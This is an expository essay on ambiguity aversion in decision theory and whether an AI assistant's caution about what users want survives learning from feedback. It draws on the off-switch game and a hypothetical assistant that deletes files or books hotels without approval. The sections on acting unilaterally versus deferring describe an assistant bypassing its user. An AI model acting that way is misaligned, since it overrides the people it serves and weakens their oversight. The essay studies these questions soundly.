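# Whether Ambiguity Aversion About Human Values Survives Learning from Feedback in AI Systems

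## Ambiguity aversion and an AI that is unsure what people want

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over otherwise similar options with unknown ones. Economists began studying it in the early 1960s as a puzzle about how people bet, and have since developed mathematical models of it. Some AI researchers are now interested in these models because an AI system that acts for people rarely knows exactly what they want, and may have no good basis for assigning a single probability to any guess. Such a system could hold several competing probability estimates and use all of them to judge each action cautiously.

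This caution might not last. People approve, reject and correct what an AI system does, and each reaction is evidence about what they want. With enough evidence, the rival estimates might converge, and the system would then make the same choices as an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

Here, *risk* means uncertainty with known probabilities, as at a roulette table, and *ambiguity* means uncertainty in which the agent has no single probability it trusts.

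### Ellsberg's two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) asked readers to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the bettor does not know how many are red; it could be any number from 0 to 100. Urn II holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. The bettor names a colour, draws a ball from one urn, and wins $100 if the colour matches.

Ellsberg reported that most people do not care whether they bet on red or black from the same urn. But they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and the same is true of black.

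No single probability fits both preferences. Let *r* be the probability that such a person puts on drawing red from Urn I. Preferring red from Urn II means that *r* is below one half. Preferring black from Urn II means that 1 − *r* is below one half, so *r* is above one half. Pessimism about Urn I does not resolve the contradiction, because lowering the probability of red raises the probability of black. The few people who prefer Urn I for both colours face the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

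The economist Frank Knight had imagined nearly the same comparison forty years earlier and concluded that the ignorant bettor would have to treat the chances as equal, but Ellsberg's respondents did not. Their choices break the axioms of the statistician L. J. Savage, who had shown that anyone whose choices obey a short list of consistency rules acts as if every event had one definite probability. When they saw the conflict, some respondents regretted their choices. Others thought it over and kept them, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. People still dispute whether ambiguity aversion is an error or a reasonable policy, and the same dispute applies to building it into a machine.

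According to Ellsberg, the quality of the bettor's information sets Urn I apart, rather than the prize or the likelihood of winning it. That quality depends on the information's "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'". This matters for an AI that learns, because only the first of these is a matter of quantity. A bettor with plenty of evidence may still face a great deal of ambiguity if the sources conflict or deserve little trust. Ellsberg also considered a bettor who has drawn two balls from Urn I, one red and one black. The reluctance to bet on that urn went down somewhat, but the pattern of choices stayed much the same.

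### Three rules for valuing an action

The standard rule is expected utility. Write *u(a, s)* for the utility of action *a* when the state of the world is *s*, and *p(s)* for the probability of that state. The value of the action is the average

$$V_{EU}(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s).$$

An agent that follows this rule has one distribution *p* and is neutral towards ambiguity, because it treats an unknown ratio and a fifty-fifty ratio the same when both have the same *p*.

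Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, replaced the single distribution with a set *C* of them, here called the belief set. Their agent works out the expected utility of an action under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure:

$$V_{worst}(a)=\min_{p\in C}\;\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s).$$

It then picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. This is the worst-case rule, or maxmin expected utility. The "worst case" is the least favourable distribution. This is milder than assuming the least favourable outcome, because the agent still averages over outcomes within each distribution.

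Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. The ambiguity aversion comes from an axiom about hedging, which says that if two actions are equally good, a random mixture of them must be at least as good as either. Urn I shows why someone might want to hedge. A bettor who tosses a fair coin to decide between red and black wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the coin turns an ambiguous bet into a merely risky one. An expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between the colours gains nothing from the coin.

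The third rule is gentler. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the agent put weights *μ(p)* on the rival distributions, a second-order prior, and pass each expected utility through an increasing function *φ* before averaging:

$$V_{smooth}(a)=\sum_{p}\mu(p)\;\varphi\!\left(\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)\right).$$

If *φ* is a straight line, the two averages reduce to one and the agent maximises expected utility. If *φ* bends downwards (is concave), disagreement among the distributions lowers the value of an action, and the penalty grows as *φ* bends more. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that the worst-case rule is the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion.

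To compare the three rules, suppose a bettor thinks that Urn I contains either 30 red balls or 70, with equal weight on each, and that winning is worth 1 and losing 0. A bet on red from Urn II is worth 0.5 under all three rules. A bet on red from Urn I is worth 0.5 under expected utility and 0.3 under the worst-case rule. For the smooth model, let *φ* be the square root, which *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) also uses in a worked example. The average of √0.3 and √0.7 is about 0.692, and squaring this to return to the original scale gives the bet a value of about 0.48. Both ambiguity-averse rules therefore favour Urn II, and by symmetry they do the same for black.

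The worst-case rule can do this because the mix of balls it assumes depends on the bet. It values a bet on red as if 30 balls were red, and a bet on black as if 70 were red. Machina and Siniscalchi show the same feature with Ellsberg's other urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The rule values a bet on black as if none of the 60 were black, and a bet against black as if all of them were, so no fixed pessimistic forecast of the urn could produce both valuations.

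### An assistant that does not know what its user wants

In an AI system, what the user wants can play the role of the unknown urn. *Value uncertainty* is an AI's uncertainty about what the people it serves want or would approve. It has little effect by itself on an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) remind readers in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that can never learn more about its objective can replace its distribution over possible objectives with their average and behave exactly as before. Value uncertainty starts to matter for such an agent once it can learn. For an ambiguity-averse agent, disagreement among its estimates changes its choices even before it learns anything.

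Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the simplest model in which learning matters. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U* well enough to act on it, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once and bypass the human, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, or in milder settings do nothing, which yields 0;
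- defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it (*U*) or switches the robot off (0).

A human who decides rationally allows the action exactly when *U* is zero or more. Deferring therefore yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. The robot's incentive to defer is the gap between that and the better of its two unilateral choices:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)\;\ge\;0.$$

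The basic theorem of the game is that this gap is never negative, and is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to its being negative. The reasoning parallels a classic result about the value of information, that free evidence cannot make an expected-utility maximiser expect to do worse. Here, the human's reply reveals the sign of *U* for free. If the reply were unrelated to *U*, as when lightning trips a switch at random, deferring would never beat the better of acting and stopping.

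*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's worth to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0, so Rob would book if those were the only choices. If Rob asks first, Alice approves the booking only if its true worth is at least 0. This has probability 0.6, and the average worth within that range is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 over booking outright equals the expected harm that Alice's veto prevents, a 0.4 chance of a booking worth −20 to her on average.

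Neth stresses that the theorem assumes a robot that maximises expected utility. He thinks designers might reasonably build a different kind of robot, partly because they will sometimes lack the information to justify precise probabilities, and partly because many people dislike ambiguity and may want their assistants to dislike it too. But he warns that agents with several probability estimates do not always value learning.

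In the basic game, though, the conclusion still holds under a different decision rule. Suppose Rob trusts no single distribution and considers every uniform distribution of the same width with a midpoint from −10 to 30. Under the worst-case rule, booking is worth −10, so without the option to ask, Rob would do nothing where an expected-utility maximiser would book. But asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 even under the least favourable distribution, so Rob still asks. A perfectly rational Alice chooses correctly whatever *U* turns out to be, so deferring is at least as good as acting or stopping in every possible case, and a rule can favour deferring without averaging over cases. Neth's worry seems to require something this game lacks, such as an assistant that learns something and then decides for itself, or a human whose answers can mislead.

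These results concern idealised agents. They describe what happens if a system comes to follow a rule like maximising expected utility, by design or through training. Whether any given system does so is an empirical question, and Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

### The approval example

One small case will recur from here on. An assistant can take an action that its user has not approved in advance, say, deleting what look like duplicate files from a shared folder. The action is worth +1 if the user wants it and −4 if she does not. Holding back is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that she wants it, the expected utility of acting is

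$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4,$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8.

An expected-utility maximiser deletes the files if its single probability is above 0.8. Under the worst-case rule, the *lowest* probability in the belief set has to be above 0.8. If an assistant's estimates run from 0.7 to 0.95, the value of deleting the files runs from −0.5 to 0.75, so an assistant using the worst-case rule holds back. An expected-utility maximiser that settled on the midpoint, 0.825, would calculate a value of 0.125 and delete them. A smooth-model assistant might do either, depending on how curved its *φ* is.

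The example deliberately leaves out the option of asking the user, because if asking had no downside and got an accurate answer, it would be better than both acting and holding back, as it was with the hotel. The example also assumes that after each occasion the assistant receives a label, wanted or unwanted, *whatever it did*. For instance, the user might go through a daily list of proposed deletions and mark every one, including those the assistant left alone. This assumption holds until the discussion of whether a cautious assistant will seek feedback at all. Without it, an assistant that held back might never learn that it should have acted.

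### Caution without ambiguity aversion

An assistant that leaves the files alone need not be averse to ambiguity. A mistake loses four times what a success gains, so a Bayesian assistant, which has a single probability and revises it by Bayes' rule, will hold back at *p* = 0.7 or 0.79. The assistant may also be averse to risk, meaning that it accepts a lower average payoff to avoid a wide spread of outcomes.

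*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how alike ambiguity aversion and risk aversion can look. Its agents choose between boxes of coloured marbles. In one version, the payoffs in the left box are known, but those of the blue marbles in the right box are not. An ambiguity-averse agent takes the left box, and so does an agent that assumes each blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or +1 and then penalises the variance. The second agent is risk-averse, since it assigns a probability to every payoff.

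Telling them apart takes more than one choice, as it did with the urns. Suppose the assistant could also take the other side of the approval example, with a payoff of +4 if the user does not want the deletion and −1 if she does. Its expected value is 4 − 5*p*, the exact negative of the original. Any expected-utility maximiser will find at least one of the two sides acceptable, provided the payoffs are utilities that already include its risk aversion. An expected-utility maximiser with a single probability of 0.7 declines the deletion and takes the opposite side. The worst-case assistant with estimates from 0.7 to 0.95 declines both, because the lowest expected value is −0.5 for the deletion and −0.75 for the opposite side. Refusing both sides indicates ambiguity aversion, which an observer could not detect just from seeing that the files were untouched.

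### Three things that can persist

"Does the caution last?" therefore covers three questions. The belief set may or may not stay wide. The attitude, meaning the rule that the assistant applies to its belief set, may or may not stay averse. And the behaviour, holding back where a less cautious agent would act, may or may not continue. In the approval example each can change without the others:

| Estimates of *p* | Rule | Value of acting | Choice |
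|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.95 | worst case | −0.50 | hold back |
| 0.84 to 0.86 | worst case | 0.20 | act |
| 0.82 to 0.99 | worst case | 0.10 | act |
| 0.70 only | worst case | −0.50 | hold back |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | expected utility at the midpoint | 0.125 | act |

The first row is the starting point. In the second, feedback has narrowed the belief set enough for the assistant to act, but its attitude to ambiguity is unchanged, so it would hesitate again over a new kind of request with wide estimates. In the third, the belief set is almost as wide as in the first, but it no longer affects the choice because all of it lies above 0.8. In the fourth, the ambiguity is gone and the assistant still holds back, as any expected-utility maximiser would at 0.7. The last row is the most worrying for a designer who relies on the caution, because the assistant is still as unsure about what the user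 wants but has stopped giving weight to the disagreement.

Klibanoff and colleagues say a main advantage of their smooth model is that it separates ambiguity, a feature of the agent's beliefs, from the agent's attitude towards it. Denti and Pomatto (2022) later gave the model a new axiomatic foundation in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*. They paid special attention to agents who believe the true distribution can be recovered from data, which is the hopeful case for an assistant that learns from labels.

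An assistant's uncertainty and its aversion to uncertainty are harder to distinguish by observing its behaviour. Machina and Siniscalchi describe a relative of the worst-case rule that mixes the lowest and highest expected utilities. With a wide belief set, this rule can rank the bets on the three-colour urn exactly as the worst-case rule does with a narrower one. In the approval example, an assistant with estimates from 0.7 to 0.95 that puts two-thirds of its weight on the worst figure and one-third on the best will value the deletion, and the bet against it, just like a strict worst-case assistant with estimates from about 0.78 to 0.87. If an assistant grows bolder over a month of feedback, it may be impossible to tell from its choices in this one case whether it has learned about its user or become less averse to ambiguity.

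## How ambiguity fades when feedback is clear

To separate learning from a change of attitude, suppose the assistant always applies the worst-case rule, so that only its beliefs can change. Suppose also that its feedback is nearly ideal. The user wants each proposed deletion with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and she labels every one. The assistant knows the error rate of her labels, which we first assume is zero.

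When feedback is clear, the worst-case assistant's belief set usually shrinks until the assistant makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser. Exceptions come from the belief set the assistant starts with or the procedure it uses to revise that set.

### Why the posteriors move together

A simplified assistant considers only two kinds of user. A strict user wants 60 per cent of the proposed deletions and a relaxed user wants 90 per cent. Before any evidence comes in, the assistant has no single probability (or prior) that its user is relaxed, so it allows every prior from 0.1 to 0.9. Its estimates of *p*, the probability that the user wants a proposed deletion, then run from 0.63 to 0.87. At the lowest estimate, deleting the files is worth 5 × 0.63 − 4 = −0.85, so the assistant holds back.

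Prior-by-prior updating applies Bayes' rule to each of these priors separately. If model *θ* gives probability *P<sub>θ</sub>(x<sup>t</sup>)* to the labels seen so far, a prior *μ* turns into the posterior

$$\mu(\theta\mid x^t)=\frac{P_\theta(x^t)\,\mu(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P_{\theta'}(x^t)\,\mu(\theta')}.$$

The likelihoods *P<sub>θ</sub>(x<sup>t</sup>)* are the same for every prior in the set, so each piece of feedback multiplies every prior's odds by the same factor. An approval is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely from a relaxed user as from a strict one, so it multiplies the odds that the user is relaxed by 1.5. A rejection is a quarter as likely from a relaxed user, so it divides those odds by 4.

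After 18 approvals and 2 rejections, every prior's odds have risen by the same factor of about 92. The most suspicious prior has gone from 1:9 to about 10:1, and the most trusting from 9:1 to about 831:1. The estimates of *p* now range from 0.873 to 0.900, and the assistant deletes the files.

The labels push all the priors in the same direction until the differences between them hardly affect the choice. The odds at the two ends of the set still differ by a factor of 81, as they did before the first label. But odds of 10 to 1 and 831 to 1 both mean that the user is very probably relaxed, and the resulting estimates of *p* are less than 0.03 apart.

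Random errors in the labels slow learning but don't stop it, as long as the assistant knows the error rate. If the user mislabels one case in ten at random, a relaxed user approves 82 per cent of deletions and a strict one 58 per cent, so an approval multiplies the odds that the user is relaxed by about 1.41. With a relaxed user, the assistant then needs about 1.7 times as many labels to reach the same confidence. But an unknown error rate can make the labels ambiguous signals, and *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) finds that such signals can keep ambiguity from ever vanishing.

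### Nine approvals instead of four

Now let *p* be any number between 0 and 1. The usual priors for an unknown rate are the Beta distributions. A Beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* works as if the assistant had already seen *a* approvals and *b* rejections, so *a* + *b* measures how much evidence the prior is worth. After *k* approvals in *n* real cases, its estimate of *p* is

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

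Only this estimate matters for the choice, because the value of acting, 5*p* − 4, is linear in *p*.

Suppose the belief set contains every Beta prior with a total weight of 2. The two imaginary observations can be divided between approvals and rejections in any proportion, so the estimates lie between

$$\frac{k}{n+2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k+2}{n+2}.$$

They start out covering everything from 0 to 1. The width of the range is 2/(*n* + 2), which depends on the number of labels and not on what they say. In the middle of the set is the uniform prior, with *a* = *b* = 1, which treats all values of *p* as equally likely. Here is what happens if every label is an approval:

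| Approvals so far | Lowest estimate | Uniform prior | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.818 | 0.909 | 1 |

A Bayesian assistant with the uniform prior is indifferent after three approvals and acts after four, while the worst-case assistant is indifferent after eight and acts after nine. In this example, ambiguity aversion delays the first deletion by five cases and has no further effect.

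The delay has a simple interpretation when the labels are mixed as well. With a little algebra, the worst-case condition *k*/(*n* + 2) > 0.8 becomes

$$k-4(n-k)>8.$$

The left-hand side is the total the assistant would have earned by acting every time. It gains 1 for each approval and loses 4 for each rejection, so four approvals make up for one rejection. The worst-case assistant acts when this total is above 8, and the uniform-prior assistant acts when it is above 3.

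If the user's true *p* is above 0.8, the score rises by 5*p* − 4 per case on average and eventually passes any fixed bar. At *p* = 0.9 it gains half a point per case, so it takes roughly 6 cases to reach 3 and 16 to reach 8. At *p* = 0.82, it takes about 30 and 80 cases. If *p* is below 0.8, the score tends to fall and both assistants end up holding back. After 70 approvals in 100 cases, the estimates range only from 0.686 to 0.706. All of them are below 0.8, so the worst-case assistant is still cautious, but for the same reason as the Bayesian one.

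The delay gives some protection against luck. If the user wants only 70 per cent of the deletions, there is a 24 per cent chance that the first four labels are all approvals, but only a 4 per cent chance that the first nine are. If she wants every deletion, the delay loses five useful deletions that the Bayesian assistant would have made.

A designer can lengthen the delay by giving the priors more weight. With total weight *s*, the estimates range from *k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*). The bar is then 4*s* for the worst-case assistant and 1.5*s* for the assistant that uses the middle prior.

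| Weight of each prior | Middle prior acts after | Worst case acts after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 approvals | 5 approvals |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 16 | 41 |
| 100 | 151 | 401 |

The extra wait is about 2.5 approvals per unit of weight. The weight represents how much evidence the assistant's starting beliefs are worth, so the designer cannot determine it from the labels and has to use another source, such as experience with other users.

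### Agreement does not require the truth

Massimo Marinacci proved the general version of this result in *Learning from ambiguous urns* (2002), for an agent who watches repeated draws, with replacement, from the same ambiguous urn. According to Marinacci and Massari's *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (2019), if every prior gives positive probability to the urn's true composition, every posterior converges to certainty about that composition, and the ambiguity fades.

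That condition is demanding for an assistant, because one of its models of the user has to be exactly right. Marinacci and Massari show that a much weaker condition is enough. They define ambiguity as fading along a sequence of observations if the largest disagreement between any two priors' predictions *for the next observation* shrinks to zero. When this happens, the most and least favourable expected utilities of any bet on that observation also converge. The definition does not require the predictions to be correct, so the priors could in principle agree on something false.

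Their theorems assume a finite list of models and a compact set of priors, each of which gives positive probability to every model. Compactness matters because it stops the set from containing priors that take some model less and less seriously without limit. (The Beta priors above allow a continuum of values of *p*, so they fall outside these theorems. There, the formula for the width shows the convergence directly.)

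The simplest sufficient condition for ambiguity to fade is that the data single out one model, so that the likelihood of every other model relative to it goes to zero as observations accumulate. All the posteriors then concentrate on that model, because no fixed prior weight can make up for a likelihood ratio that keeps shrinking toward zero.

A second theorem gives the condition in terms of the process that generates the data. One model has to be closest to the truth in average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a model predicts the data, per observation, than the true probabilities do. The closest model may still be a poor one.

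If the assistant has models only of strict and relaxed users, and its user wants 78 per cent of the deletions, neither model is right. The relaxed model has the smaller divergence (0.062 against 0.073), so every posterior will converge on it. The ambiguity disappears, but the assistant values each deletion at 0.5 when it is really worth −0.1. The same happens for any true rate between about 77.4 and 80 per cent. More labels make this worse because they remove the disagreement that kept the assistant cautious but leave the error in place. An agent that doubts all of its models needs another source of caution.

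Marinacci and Massari give several examples with an urn of three balls. The agent believes that either one or two of the balls are white and the rest are red. It has two priors, which give the two-white urn probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4. If white comes up three-fifths of the time, both posteriors converge on the two-white urn, although that urn would produce white two-thirds of the time. They also converge if someone secretly swaps the urns to produce the repeating pattern white, white, red, even though the agent wrongly believes the draws are random.

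If the draws alternate between white and red, the predictions from the two priors never converge. After every even number of draws, the two models have equal likelihoods, so the probabilities of white on the next draw return to their starting values of 1/2 and 7/12. Random draws from a half-white urn have a similar effect, because the likelihoods keep returning to a tie. For the assistant with two kinds of user, the evidence balances in this way only if the true approval rate is about 77.4 per cent.

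Marinacci and Massari point out that with a finite list of models that treat observations as independent, ties occur only for an exceptional set of true rates. But they are cautious about concluding that ambiguity usually fades in practice, because real models and real processes are not picked at random. Their counterexample is the stock market, where investors have enormous amounts of data and several models of returns, but no test has established which model is best. I expect predicting a person's wishes to be at least as messy.

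Ambiguity can also fade when several models tie for best, provided that they make the same predictions. The third theorem in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* covers this case, and requires the true process to give every outcome a positive probability after every history. Otherwise two models could agree about everything that happens and disagree about things that never do. For example, an urn might have possible colours *a*, *b* and *c* but only ever produce *a*. Both models give *a* probability 1/2, but one gives *b* 3/8 and *c* 1/8, and the other reverses them. If two priors put 0.3 and 0.7 on the first model, their probabilities for *b* stay at 0.2 and 0.3 for ever. An assistant that only ever sees labels on duplicate files could face the same lasting ambiguity about other requests.

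These conditions are sufficient for ambiguity to fade. Marinacci and Massari could not prove that they are necessary, but the examples in which ambiguity persists suggest that they cannot be relaxed much.

### The smooth model loses its penalty

The smooth ambiguity model reaches the same end by another route. Its agent revises its second-order prior over the models by Bayes' rule. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves what happens to the penalty for disagreement when the observations are independent and the number of possible states is finite. If the true model *π*† lies in the support of the second-order prior (roughly, if the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of it), then with probability one

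$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\int \varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]\big)\,\mu_N(d\pi)=\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}[u(f)]\big),$$

where *f* is the action and *μ<sub>N</sub>* is the posterior after *N* observations. Undoing *φ* on the right leaves the ordinary expected utility of the action under the true model. The parameter that measured ambiguity aversion has dropped out.

The attitude to ambiguity is the same, since *φ* is as curved as before. But the posterior has concentrated on one model, so there is no longer any variation in expected utility across models to penalise.

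The ambiguity-aversion parameter *c* has no effect in the limit, but it controls how long the assistant's caution lasts. In the approval example, let the second-order prior be uniform over *p*, let *φ(x)* = −*e*<sup>−*cx*</sup>, and let every label be an approval. With *c* = 1, the assistant acts after 5 approvals, one more than the ambiguity-neutral Bayesian needs. With *c* = 4, it acts after 12.

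The parameter also drops out of the limiting value if the true model is missing from the prior's support. Hashidate explains, just after the proposition, that the posterior then concentrates on the model in the support that is closest to the truth, and the limiting value is again a plain expected utility. This relies on a classical result by the statistician Robert Berk and on there being a single closest model. The smooth-model assistant can therefore make the same confident mistake about the 78 per cent user.

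The proposition is a side result in a paper about when an agent that distrusts both its models and its weights on them behaves as if it had only one penalty. Hashidate includes it to rule out learning as a way of arriving at such a penalty, and concludes that learning substitutes for this kind of ambiguity aversion.

### Belief sets that never narrow

In the example of the strict and relaxed users, the assistant cannot learn if it admits *every* prior from 0 to 1 rather than only those from 0.1 to 0.9. This vacuous belief set looks like an honest way to represent complete ignorance, but Heyen (2014) notes in *Learning under Ambiguity* that updating the full set prior by prior gives back the full set, whatever the data.

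This is because, for any run of labels and any posterior, some prior produces that posterior. After 18 approvals and 2 rejections, which multiply the odds on "relaxed" by 92, a prior that started at 1 to 92 has reached even odds, but one that started at 1 to 9,200 has only reached 1 to 100. Further labels will move both, but there are always more extreme priors. So the lowest estimate of *p* stays at 0.6, the worst-case value of acting stays at −1, and the assistant never deletes anything.

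Heyen recommends ruling out the full set by requiring each prior to give every model some minimum weight. Even with a tiny minimum, the worst-case assistant will act given enough approvals. If every prior gives "relaxed" at least 1 chance in 20, it acts after nine straight approvals. At 1 in 1,000 it needs 19, and at 1 in a million it needs 36. The number needed grows only logarithmically as the minimum shrinks, because each approval multiplies the odds of "relaxed". In the Beta example, the cap on the total weight serves the same purpose. Without it, however many labels there were, some prior would be heavy enough to outweigh them.

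Setting a model's weight to exactly zero has a much larger effect than setting it to one in a million. Suppose that one prior in the set excludes all values of *p* above 0.75, and that the user's true *p* is 0.9. The posterior from that prior rises towards 0.75 and stays there, where acting is worth −0.25. Even if every other prior in the set converges on 0.9, this one permanently stops the assistant from acting, because the worst-case rule uses only the lowest value. Marinacci's theorem and its successors avoid the problem by requiring positive weight on the models that matter.

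*Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* (Zimper, 2011) studies a related class of models in which clear feedback can increase ambiguity. The agents' beliefs are neo-additive capacities, which means that each agent has an ordinary probability distribution but puts only part of its confidence in it, and gives the rest to the best and worst outcomes. Under three of the standard rules for updating these beliefs, they become more ambiguous as the agent sees more data.

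The purely pessimistic version shows why. Let the agent withhold a share *δ* of its confidence from its distribution and assign it to the worst outcome. After it observes the data *E*, to which its distribution gave probability *π(E)*, the full Bayesian rule changes the share to

$$\frac{\delta}{\delta+(1-\delta)\,\pi(E)}.$$

Any particular long sequence of labels is improbable in advance, so *π(E)* shrinks and the share approaches 1. Suppose the assistant starts with *δ* = 0.1 and a uniform prior over *p*, and sees only approvals. Its lowest probability that the user wants the next deletion starts at 0.45, peaks at 0.56 after two approvals, well short of 0.8, and then falls to 0.43 after nine and 0.08 after a hundred.

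This counterintuitive result arises because the withheld share leaves room for any hypothesis about the labels, including the hypothesis that the user would approve exactly a hundred deletions and object to the next one. That hypothesis predicted the data perfectly, so it gains weight relative to the ordinary prior. Zimper finds that a fourth updating rule allows the agent to learn consistently, but only if the agent no longer shows ambiguity attitudes after one round of updating.

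### When the assistant discards implausible priors

Another way to deal with stubborn priors is to drop the ones that predict badly. Epstein and Schneider score each prior by the probability it gave to the observed data, keep only those that score at least a fraction *α* of the best score, and update those by Bayes' rule. Setting *α* = 1 keeps only the best-scoring priors, which is strict maximum-likelihood updating, while *α* = 0 keeps them all, which is prior-by-prior updating again. For any *α* above 0, even an agent with a vacuous belief set can learn.

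The agent can also learn much too quickly. Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating*, shows this with two urns of three balls each. Each urn contains one black ball, one white ball and a third that is either black or white. A fair coin flip decided the third ball's colour in the risky urn, and nobody knows how it was decided in the ambiguous urn. The agent uses the worst-case rule, starts with every possible prior about the ambiguous urn, and sets *α* to 4/5.

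Before any draws, a bet on black from the risky urn has an expected payoff of 1/2, and the same bet on the ambiguous urn has a worst-case payoff of 1/3, so the agent prefers the risky urn. The agent then draws a black ball from each urn and puts both back. For the risky urn, the probability that the third ball is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which raises the bet's expected payoff to 5/9, or about 0.556.

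For the ambiguous urn, the best-scoring prior assigns probability 1 to the third ball being black, and so assigned the draw a probability of 2/3. The agent discards every prior that assigned the draw a probability below 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15. The remaining priors put a probability of at least 3/5 on the third ball being black, and Bayes' rule raises this to at least 3/4. The worst-case payoff is now 7/12, or about 0.583, so the agent prefers the ambiguous urn even though it has seen the same evidence from both.

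The agent is still ambiguity-averse, because it evaluates the bet at the lowest of its remaining estimates, but the test has eliminated the even-handed prior and all the more pessimistic ones. Heyen traces the anomaly to the treatment of extreme priors. A wider belief set contains more extreme priors, which fit a short run of data best and so raise the standard that moderate priors have to meet. As a result, an agent that starts with a wider set than another can end up with more optimistic beliefs. This cannot happen under prior-by-prior updating, because a set that contains another before the evidence still contains it afterwards.

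In the approval example, the anomaly can lead an assistant that claims to know nothing about the user and assumes the worst to act sooner than a Bayesian one. Suppose the first assistant admits every prior over strict and relaxed users and sets *α* to 0.9. After a single approval, the priors it keeps, once updated, all put at least 7/9 on the user being relaxed. Its lowest estimate of *p* is then 0.833, and it starts deleting files. A Bayesian assistant that began with even odds has an estimate of 0.78 at this point and waits for another approval.

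Choosing a smaller *α* does not always solve this. In the three-ball example, any value below 3/4 prevents the switch after one draw, but Heyen proves that for every *α* above 0, the problem returns for some urn and some run of draws. In the 2014 paper, Heyen considers protecting certain priors from rejection, but prefers the simpler remedy of keeping all the priors and setting a minimum on their weights.

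A test can also be lenient enough to preserve ambiguity permanently. Zimper and Ma (2016), in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity*, designed one to account for experiments in which people's violations of Savage's axioms outlasted statistical learning. Their rule takes the log-likelihood of the data under each model, averages it using the prior's weights, and keeps a prior *μ* if

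$$\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\ln P_\theta(x^t)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\max_{\mu'}\sum_\theta \mu'(\theta)\ln P_\theta(x^t).$$

Log-likelihoods of this kind are negative, so raising the "stubbornness" parameter *γ* above 1 lowers the standard and lets more priors through.

The ambiguity lasts because the test compares log-likelihoods. Under the Epstein and Schneider test, which compares likelihoods directly, the score of a prior that excludes the truth shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the best score, so any positive *α* eventually eliminates it. Log-likelihoods grow in proportion to the number of observations, so the ratio between two of them settles to a constant, and a prior that is wrong by a small enough margin can pass the log-likelihood test forever. Priors that give weight to the truth converge on it, so any lasting disagreement has to come from priors that give it none.

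Suppose each of the assistant's priors puts all its weight on a single value of *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, and the user's true *p* is 0.9. With *γ* = 1, only the prior at 0.9 survives in the long run. With *γ* = 1.1, the priors from about 0.81 to 0.96 survive, and the worst-case assistant acts. With *γ* = 1.2, those from about 0.76 to 0.97 survive, and the worst-case assistant holds back however many labels it sees.

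A designer could use Zimper and Ma's rule to build an assistant that stays cautious no matter how much clear feedback it receives. But the width of the final belief set depends on *γ*, which the designer picks, and under this rule a million labels justify no more confidence than the first few thousand. With this user, the deletions the assistant declines would have been worth an average of 0.5 each.

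## What happens when the reliability of feedback is unknown

Until now the assistant has known how often its labels are wrong, but a real assistant may have no good estimate of this. A user reviewing forty proposed deletions at the end of the day might read every line before approving them all, or she might approve them because the list looks about right. The assistant sees forty approvals either way. Each one is an *ambiguous signal*, a piece of evidence whose reliability the assistant does not know.

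When the error rate is unknown, many corrections are possible, and an assistant that follows the worst-case rule must use the least favourable one. Collecting more labels may not narrow the range of possible corrections at all.

### Urns that someone keeps refilling

The standard model of this situation comes from Epstein and Schneider, who motivate it with bets on three kinds of urn. Every urn holds five balls, each black or white. A fair coin flip determines the colour of one ball, called the coin ball. The agent repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back.

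The *risky urn* contains two black balls, two white balls and the coin ball. The *fixed urn* also contains a coin ball, but the agent knows only that the other four balls include at least one black and at least one white. The *changing urns* start out like the fixed urn, and the coin ball keeps its colour throughout. But before each draw a new administrator replaces the other four balls, again with at least one of each colour. No administrator knows what the earlier ones did or what anyone has drawn.

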